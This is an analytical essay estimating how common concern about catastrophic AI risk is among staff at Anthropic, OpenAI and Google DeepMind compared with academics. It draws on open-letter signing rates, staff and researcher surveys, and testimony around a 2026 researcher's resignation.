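The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted 15 current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signers. Less than nine months later, 1,054 people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the pacing statement in a single day, which looks like a sudden rise in concern.

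Part of the 70-fold increase is due to hiring. If the three companies doubled in size between 2025 and 2026, the combined signing rate rose from about 0.11% to 4%, or 35-fold. Counting people from all of Google in 2026, but only those from Google DeepMind in 2025, also exaggerates the increase somewhat.

Growing concern can't by itself explain a 35-fold increase, because no more than 100% of staff can be concerned. Even if only 5% were concerned in October 2025, a smaller share than signed the 2023 extinction statement at Anthropic, that share could have grown at most 20-fold. If 20% were already concerned, it could have grown at most fivefold, so other factors must have increased signing at least sevenfold.

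The 2023 rates are another reason to doubt that signature counts measure how many staff are concerned. At Anthropic, the signing rate went from about 9% for the extinction statement to 0.1–0.2% for the superintelligence statement, and then up to 9.8%. At OpenAI, it went from 5% to less than 0.1% and then to 3.3%. If these rates tracked concern, nearly all the people who were worried in 2023 would have stopped worrying by 2025 and started again by the following summer. It is much more likely that the superintelligence statement was unusually hard for lab employees to sign, or that few of them heard about it in time.

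The signers of the 2025 statement demanded a prohibition, while those of the 2026 statement wanted an option that governments might never use. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who is against stopping AI development, called the 2026 statement the first such letter that seemed "meaningfully reasonable". McCoy would presumably have refused to sign a call for a prohibition, however worrying the risks. The 2026 statement's mild wording must also have attracted some people who aren't worried, so it probably raised q as well as p.

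No leader of the three labs signed in 2025, while several did in 2026. The effect of employer support is hard to separate from the effect of wording, because the companies backed the texts that restricted them least. The SB 1047 letter helps a little, because OpenAI was lobbying against that bill and 1–2% of its staff still signed, more than ten times the rate for the superintelligence statement. An employer's disapproval can therefore reduce signatures without reducing them to almost nothing.

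Wider recruiting could have raised the signing rate without any change in opinion. If, to use invented figures, 10% of the concerned staff had a real chance to sign in 2025 and 70% had one in 2026, the rate would have risen sevenfold. The share with a real chance to sign probably did rise, since the pacing statement evidently circulated inside the labs before its release and the 2025 statement apparently did not. A sevenfold gain from recruiting and a fivefold gain from milder wording and employer support would together account for the whole 35-fold increase.

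Much also happened between the two statements. Axios lists three disclosures by the labs in the months before the pacing statement. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, it reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in one week before the statement came out. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had made OpenAI pause its model training.

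David Krueger told Nolan that many signers probably felt a general unease that had several causes. This seems right, since Anthropic's signing rate was three times OpenAI's. If the break-in had been the main cause, one might expect the highest rate at OpenAI, whose models were responsible.

A few signers have said that their views changed. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now "kind of" wishes they were harder to find. McCoy wrote that recent events showed alignment needs more work than people had thought. However, the same events could lead someone who has been worried for years to decide that it is finally time to speak, so a new signature isn't necessarily evidence of new concern.

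Most of the increase in signatures between the two statements probably came from differences in wording, recruiting and employer support. Concern at the labs probably grew too, since the events in between were alarming and some people report that their views changed. Releasing the superintelligence statement again, with the same text and a proper campaign inside the labs, would have been a much better test of whether opinion had changed.

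### The same people sign again

Several lab employees have signed more than one letter. Neel Nanda signed the extinction statement, the right-to-warn letter and *Pacing the Frontier* while working at Google DeepMind. Daniel Ziegler signed the right-to-warn letter as a former OpenAI employee and *Pacing the Frontier* as an Anthropic employee. Chris Olah and Jan Leike of Anthropic signed both the SB 1047 letter and *Pacing the Frontier*. Evan Hubinger, Victoria Krakovna, Nicholas Joseph and Leo Gao signed both the extinction statement and *Pacing the Frontier*.

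Adding up the signatures on all the letters would count Nanda three times. Matching names easily corrects that error, except where people signed anonymously. The letters are also not independent samples of opinion. When a second letter circulates among the friends and colleagues of people who signed the first, it can repeat whatever bias the first one had, so it doesn't check the first result the way a second random poll would.

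The right-to-warn letter shows how strong this effect is. At least three of its seven named signatories (Nanda, Ziegler and William Saunders), or 43%, also signed the pacing statement, compared with about 4% of all staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of the other four had left the industry and were not eligible to sign, so the rate among those who were eligible was higher than 43%.

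Estimating the number of concerned employees from the overlap between two letters' signatories would give too low a figure. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If each catch has 100 animals and 20 appear in both, the population is about 100 × 100 / 20, or 500. The method assumes that every animal is equally easy to catch both times, but some employees sign almost everything and others never sign. This makes the overlap between letters too large, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate. An overlap of 80 instead of 20 would give 125.

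Nanda's third signature shows that Nanda is still concerned, but it is little evidence of anyone else's views. thezvi quotes Nanda's explanation that coordinating a change of pace may become necessary and would need preparation, so having the option is "obviously good". First-time signatures are better evidence of how widespread concern is. Even if every lab employee who signed one of the four letters from 2023 to 2025 with usable counts had signed again in July 2026, more than 800 of the 1,134 names on the new list would probably be first-time signers. Many of them had not yet joined a lab when the earlier letters came out, so their absence from those letters doesn't suggest that they were unconcerned then.

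### What Anthropic's staff expect from AI

Anthropic's poll of its own staff began less than two weeks after the pacing statement came out. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* reports that the 1,334 respondents came from all departments. To compare them with US adults, the researchers weighted the public's answers to match the population but did not weight the staff's answers to match the company.

If the company invited all its staff, the response rate was about 24% (1,334 out of LinkedIn's July headcount of 5,567). At that rate, the respondents could differ noticeably from the rest of the staff. For example, people excited about AI's economic effects may have been more willing to fill in a questionnaire about them.

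The poll had no question about catastrophe, so it can't be used to estimate c. It does show how widely staff hold one of the pacing statement's premises. Sacher and colleagues report that more than half of the respondents thought AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with one in 20 US workers. On average, staff thought AI could handle 75% of their working hours by then, while employed US adults estimated 28%.

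These expectations are much more common than signing. About 1,200 respondents thought that AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Even if every employee who didn't answer the poll disagreed, those respondents would make up 22% of the company, more than double the share who signed the pacing statement. A person can expect AI to make great discoveries and look forward to it, but far more Anthropic employees might have been receptive to a letter whose signers warn of very rapid progress than signed it.

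The internal poll's response rate is also a rough guide to p, the share of concerned employees who signed. Answering the poll takes a few minutes and offends nobody, yet only about a quarter of the staff did it, so it would be odd to assume that nearly all concerned employees signed a public statement within a day. If 24% of them signed and no unconcerned employees did (q = 0), 41% of Anthropic's staff would be concerned. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because worried people have a stronger motive to sign a statement than to fill in a survey, and their friends may have urged them to sign.

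The company could easily have asked respondents two more questions: how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and whether they had signed the pacing statement. The answers would have given rough values for c, p and q at the lab with the highest signing rate.

### The September 2026 resignation

Other evidence comes from people who describe their colleagues' views. Jacob Coxon researched how to train AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning in early September 2026. In posts that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes, Coxon claimed that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity this decade.

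Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly backed parts of this account. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct about what people at the company believe. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

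Hubinger and Marks confirmed Coxon's description of the staff's beliefs. They did not resign, and Nolan quotes nothing from them that endorses Coxon's charge that neither company is acting responsibly. The word "could" also doesn't specify how likely the staff think extinction is.

This testimony has an advantage over signatures because an insider can describe colleagues who would never sign anything. Coxon trained models instead of working on safety, so the colleagues Coxon knew best may have been more typical of technical staff. Hubinger and Marks lead safety teams, which people rarely join unless they are already concerned. None of the three said what percentage of their colleagues were concerned, and people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

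Coxon's comparison of the two companies may partly explain the threefold gap in signing rates. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but feel bound to win the race before somebody less careful does. If so, a larger share of staff are concerned at Anthropic, and the gap is not all due to differences in how likely concerned staff are to sign. Few people have worked at both companies and compared them so plainly, but this is still one person's impression, and Coxon's view of OpenAI comes from an earlier job.

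At least some of OpenAI's leaders are concerned. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a debate inside the company over how far and how fast the race can safely go. It quoted Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Like the signature lists, this is better evidence about senior staff than about everyone else.

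Marks's remark about seniority, if true, complicates the arithmetic. Senior people are easier to recruit and have less to fear, so their p is probably higher. If their c is also higher, the lists contain many of them for both reasons, and it would be a mistake to assume that junior employees share their views.

Coxon's resignation is strong evidence of Coxon's own conviction. It came when Anthropic was reportedly preparing to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon had also signed the pacing statement in July, as one of more than 500 people from Anthropic, but a reader could not tell from that signature whether the signer was about to quit or had been mildly persuaded by a colleague.

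### Who joins a lab and who leaves

A lab's staff are not a random sample of people who understand AI. Some joined because they were worried. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google, in a comment that thezvi reproduces, described choosing a career in AI safety out of a belief that highly capable AI could go "very well or very badly for humanity". The argument that a careful lab should build such AI before a careless one does also gives worried people a reason to join. Others who are just as worried refuse to work at any lab, so a count of lab staff misses their views.

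People who lose faith in a company may leave it. Platformer reported that Leike and a handful of other safety staff left OpenAI in the spring of 2024. When such people move to a competitor, they lower the share of concerned staff at one lab and raise it at another, without changing the total. At least five of the Anthropic employees who signed the pacing statement used to work at OpenAI: Leike, Ziegler, Saunders, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov. They are only 1% of Anthropic's signers, so moves like theirs would have to be much more common to explain the difference between the two companies.

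Departures change a company's average view slowly. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 300 of them concerned, and in one year 20% of the concerned staff leave but only 10% of the others do. The concerned share falls from 30% to about 28%. If the lab then doubles in size and only 10% of the new recruits are concerned, the share falls to about 19%.

Recruitment has had the larger effect at Anthropic. The company had 160 employees in July 2023, so even if all of them had stayed, they would make up only 3% of the 5,567 in July 2026. Staff views today are mostly those of people who joined in the last three years, when the company could offer high pay, prestige and the prospect of valuable shares. These incentives probably attracted many people who care less about catastrophe than the founders did.

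Anthropic's signing rates in 2023 and 2026 don't show that concern became less common as the company hired more people. The newcomers may be as concerned as the early staff were, perhaps because the company selects for concern or because working with the models has worried them. But the Center for AI Safety required signatories to be prominent, which lowered the 2023 rate, so concern could have become less common at Anthropic while the signing rate stayed about the same.

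Selection also affects how strongly staff concern counts as evidence about the technology. If an engineer joined without any worries and became alarmed by what the models could do, that is some evidence that the models are alarming. If the engineer was alarmed before applying, the worry came from arguments that anybody outside could have read. The signature would look the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, a lab would have to ask its employees about the risk when they join and every year after that, including the year they leave.

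## Lab staff and academics compared

If people become worried because of what they see inside a lab, concern should be more common among lab staff than among researchers who understand AI but work elsewhere, such as academics. The extinction statement is the best place to start comparing lab staff with academics, because many people in both groups signed it and most signers gave an employer.

### Signing rates for the extinction statement

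By October 2024, about 388 academics and 110 frontier lab employees had signed the extinction statement. There are far more academics in the world than lab employees, and about 228 of the 388 worked outside AI. The best comparison for the lab employees is the roughly 160 academics whom the Center for AI Safety tagged as "AI Scientists".

Turning the 160 signers into a rate requires the number of academics who work on AI. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022 for their survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some of these people worked for companies. If three quarters were at universities, there were about 16,000 academics, and 160 signers would be 1% of them. Three quarters is a guess, but the rate would only range from 0.7% if all of them were academics to 1.5% if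 half were.

Many authors were students, which matters more because the Center would probably not have published their signatures. If a fifth of the academic authors, or about 3,300, were professors or held similar posts, 5% of that group signed.

Using all computer science faculty as the denominator has the opposite effect. A worldwide count is hard to find, but 5,000 universities with ten faculty each would give 50,000. The number of signers would also rise slightly, perhaps to 200, because the Center tagged some computer scientists as "Other Notable Figures". The rate would then be 0.4%.

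| Group | Signers by October 2024 | Assumed size of group | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science faculty | about 200 | 50,000 | 0.4% |
| Academic authors at six AI venues | about 160 | 16,000 | 1% |
| The same authors without students | about 160 | 3,300 | 5% |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 108 | 1,700–3,200 | 3–6% |

Lab employees therefore signed at roughly ten times the rate of computer science faculty, three to six times the rate of academic AI authors, and about the same rate as established AI academics.

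The labs' headcounts also include recruiters, lawyers and office managers, while the author list contains only researchers. If half of the labs' employees did technical work and nearly all the signers were among them, the labs' rate would double to 7–13%. The most comparable groups are probably the labs' technical staff and academics past the student stage. The technical staff signed at a higher rate, perhaps twice the academics' rate but far less than ten times it.

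Even a twofold difference could come from the organisers' networks. It is much easier to reach most of the researchers at three companies than at hundreds of universities, and the text had circulated at several labs before its release. Among academics, the organisers probably relied on people they knew. Dan Hendrycks had recently finished a doctorate at Berkeley, and three of the leading signatories of *Statement on AI Risk* (Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Anca Dragan) were Berkeley professors. Suppose the text reached 60% of the labs' technical staff but only 30% of established AI academics. If 10% of the lab staff and 5% of the academics signed, then about 17% of those who saw the text signed it in both groups.

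After 30 May 2023, anyone in the field could read about the statement and sign it online, which should have reduced any head start lab staff had. But over the next 16 months, the number of lab employees on the list nearly doubled, while the number of AI academics grew by about 60%. This suggests that lab staff were more willing to sign, but the evidence is weak because the labs were hiring quickly and the Center took time to publish names.

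### Academics for and against SB 1047

Academics wrote to California's politicians both for and against SB 1047. On 7 August 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". The other two signers were Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard. The four noted that under the bill, companies would assess their own risks and would not need a licence or permission to train a model. They considered the dangers "probable and significant enough" to require safety testing, and thought some could emerge within years. They supported the whistleblower protections because of lab employees' accounts of "reckless" development, so their views depended partly on what insiders had said.

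More academics, again including Lessig, backed the bill in early September. According to Axios, they called it a "solid step forward" while admitting that it did not address every risk. In a press release after the veto, the bill's sponsors (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) claimed that more than 70 academic researchers supported it.

The best-known academic opponent was Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford. In a commentary for Fortune, Li (2024) argued that the bill would make developers liable for misuse they could not predict. She also thought its required "kill switch" would deter people from building on open models, because someone might later shut those models down. University researchers depend on open models because they have too little computing power to train comparable ones. Li accepted that academic models were too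 small for the bill to cover, but feared it would cover them if universities ever got a fairer share of investment.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered her point by point in *Dear Fei-Fei*. He wrote that, as he understood the latest version, the shutdown requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control.

Faculty, postdocs and graduate students from seven University of California campuses signed a statement against the bill in the same week as Li's article, along with postdocs and students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, quoted the statement while running its own campaign against the bill, but did not say how many people had signed. The signatories expected the bill to harm open models and the Californian economy "in the service of questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical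 public benefits", and objected to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting".

Another 21 people with university affiliations, ten of them faculty, signed *Open Letter*, the petition to veto the bill. Surya Ganguli of Stanford wanted the state to regulate uses of AI and leave developers free to release open models. William Wang of the University of California, Santa Barbara, feared that the bill would divert resources from teaching and research.

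At least 37 current lab employees publicly supported the bill, and five people at a lab or its parent company publicly opposed it. More than 70 academics supported it and at least 21 opposed it, as did an uncounted number of signers from California's universities. If there were 20 such signers, academic supporters outnumbered opponents by nearly two to one, but if there were 200, opponents outnumbered supporters by three to one. The two sides also judged different versions of the bill. In mid-August, after Li and the University of California signers had criticised it, legislators amended the bill and dropped a proposed new state regulator.

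Even an exact count would be a poor measure of concern, because academics had a reason to oppose the bill that few lab employees shared. A professor whose students work on open models could fear that the bill would harm their research and still be very worried about AI. Li did not dismiss catastrophic risk in her article, though she complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. The University of California signers, however, called the bill's benefits hypothetical and the forecasts of risk unscientific, so most of them were probably less worried than the lab employees who wrote to Newsom a month later.

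### Letters that only lab staff could sign

Only current and former lab employees could sign the right-to-warn letter. *Pacing the Frontier* was also a statement by employees of AI companies, so the lack of signatures from professors who didn't work at one is not evidence of what professors thought of it. Comparing the two groups would have required circulating the same text in computer science departments that week.

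The superintelligence statement was open to anyone and has more than 120,000 signatories, but nobody seems to have published a count of the AI academics among them. Many academics also signed the pause letter, but there is no reliable count of lab signers to compare them with.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

A survey counts people who are not worried as well as people who are, and it lets researchers ask both groups how likely they think a catastrophe is. Grace and colleagues ran theirs in October 2023, less than five months after the extinction statement. They wrote individually to every author they could find from the six venues and offered $50 for a reply. To avoid attracting people who were already worried, they left AI risk out of the invitation. They received replies from 2,778 people, 15% of those they reached.

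The researchers randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

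The median is the middle answer. The means are two to three times as high because a minority of respondents gave very large probabilities.

These answers are rough. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, since it is one of the ways AI could cause extinction, but the respondents' median estimate for it was twice as high. Grace and colleagues also mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

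Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey itself, after headlines reported that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines left out how much the respondents disagreed. On two of the three questions, at least half of them gave 5% or less, but between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, put at least a 10% chance on extinction or something as bad.

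Worried people may have been more likely to take part. However, AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey by the research group that ran it, reports that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. They are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about something they had hardly considered.

Grace and colleagues found a median answer of 5% among both academics and people in industry. On this evidence, a typical company researcher in 2023 was no more worried than a typical academic. But most people in the AI industry do not work at frontier labs, and a median doesn't show how many people in each group gave very high answers. Company researchers may also be less likely to reply. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019, found that respondents were more likely than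 non-respondents to work in academia.

The survey can be used to estimate what share of concerned academics signed the extinction statement. Suppose 40% of established AI academics were concerned, meaning they put at least a 10% chance on an outcome as bad as extinction. If 5% of established AI academics signed, and only concerned people did, then one concerned academic in eight signed. OpenAI's signing rate was also about 5%, as it would be if 40% of its staff were concerned and one in eight of those signed. If 40% of Anthropic's staff were concerned, its 9% rate would mean that nearly one concerned employee in four signed, which is easy to believe of a small company whose chief executive had signed. The labs' signing rates in 2023 are therefore consistent with lab staff and academics being equally worried.

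The survey also gives a better sense of proportion than a list of names. Much of the coverage of the extinction statement named Yoshua Bengio, its second signatory, but when he took the survey, his answer counted no more than anyone else's.

### Newer surveys and interviews

The 2023 answers are three years old, and AI has advanced much faster than most respondents forecast. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. AI Impacts also describes a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had about 50% more respondents but a response rate of only 4%.

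In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, about 10% of those invited. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for three of the statements.

| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
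| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

People in industry seem slightly less worried than academics on the first two statements and slightly more worried on the third. These differences could easily be due to chance. Field's percentages for each profession fit a total of 86 people, which would mean 57 academics, 14 people in industry and eight safety researchers. With groups of that size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.35 on the first statement, more than the actual difference of 0.30.

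The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is far larger. Most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship in Cambridge, so they are not a random sample. Still, the result suggests that concern depends more on what people work on than on whether a company or a university employs them. Safety researchers probably make up a larger share of staff at a frontier lab than in a typical computer science department, and that alone could make concern more common at labs.

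The survey Sandle reported in 2026 combined academics with lab staff, but Field and colleagues separate the two groups. Of the 25 people they interviewed in August and September 2025, seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics.

The interviewees at labs had all thought seriously about AI systems that improve themselves, and they described discussing the subject regularly at work. The academics had often given it little thought, and one doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path from coding assistants to automated research, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles, such as teaching AI to recognise a really original idea. Most of the interviewees who expressed little concern were academics.

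But the two groups' views overlapped a good deal. At least nine of the 14 interviewees who had never worked at a frontier lab called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Because the sample was small and selective, the interviews are better evidence of how the two groups talk about the risk than of how many people in each are worried.

### People who belong to both groups

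Dawn Song and Anca Dragan signed the extinction statement as Berkeley professors. Three years later, Song signed the pacing statement as Meta's vice president for AI research, and Dragan signed it as Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment. A comparison of the two lists by affiliation would show two worried academics replaced by two worried company employees, even if neither woman had changed her mind.

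Other people had two employers when they signed. Samuel Bowman held posts at New York University and Anthropic in 2023, and David Silver is listed under both Google DeepMind and University College London. The rates above include them as lab employees, which makes little difference at labs with many signers but can have a larger effect where few people signed. If Song had moved to Meta before signing, Meta's count would have risen from two to three.

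Surveys have the same difficulty. Grace and colleagues thank several respondents by name, including Erik Jenner, who was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he took part in 2023. By July 2026 he was a research scientist at Google and had signed the pacing statement.

Hiring can also change the gap between the groups without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose that 40% of 16,000 AI academics and 30% of 2,000 lab employees are concerned, and that 200 of the concerned academics take jobs at labs. The concerned share at the labs would rise from 30% to 36%. The share at universities would fall by less than one percentage point, because there are many more academics.

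### Reasons for a possible gap

Lab staff may be more worried because they know more. They often use new models before the public does. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. A former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people at labs had seen earlier arguments against rapid progress that "just turned out to be false". This experience gives lab staff good reason to expect faster progress than academics do, but fast progress need not be catastrophic. The four former lab researchers also disagreed about how clear the path to automated research is, so inside experience doesn't lead everyone to the same conclusion.

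Self-selection is at least as plausible. Some of the lab researchers said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join a lab. Song and Dragan fit this account, since both signed the extinction statement before taking jobs at Meta and Google, but two people can't establish a pattern.

Another possibility is that lab staff have read more about AI risk. In Field's survey, the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. About 70% of the academics had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Field concludes that safety researchers should start by explaining their basic concepts. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so familiarity could be a result of concern as much as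 a cause.

Financial interests could distort what either group says. Sceptical interviewees told Field and colleagues that labs have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do, because they depend on investors. Academics may have money at stake too. Fortune (2024) noted that Li's start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, whereas the short biography with her August article described her only as a computer scientist. Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia signed the petition for a veto as Berkeley professors, but they also co-founded Databricks, which had released an open AI model that spring. These interests do not refute their arguments, and many academics without a company agreed with them, but academics' signatures on SB 1047 are not automatically more disinterested than those of lab staff.

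Social circles probably explain more. Researchers told Field and colleagues that their peers at similar institutions tended to share their views. A lab researcher was impressed that the company's leaders brought up the dangers of self-improving AI themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, in which a person who doesn't criticise an idea seems not to know enough. Someone with no firm opinion could become more concerned at a lab and less concerned in academia. The two groups' beliefs would then really differ, but that difference would be poor evidence about the risk itself.

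A professor who signs a statement about AI risk rarely contradicts an employer, which should make signing easier for academics than for lab staff. On its own, this would lead equally worried academics to sign at a higher rate, but they can have other reasons to stay quiet. A lab researcher said that people in universities fear losing funding if they discuss AI risk, and a doctoral student said that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Tenure protects a professor's job, but a sceptical reviewer can still reject a grant application, and students have no tenure.

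Some worried academics may not have signed the extinction statement for fear of ridicule. In the anonymous survey a few months later, about 40% of AI researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more, while about 1% of academic AI authors are on the list of signatories. Fear of ridicule could explain a little of that difference, but most of these researchers were probably never asked to sign, and the Center would not have published many of their names even if they had signed.
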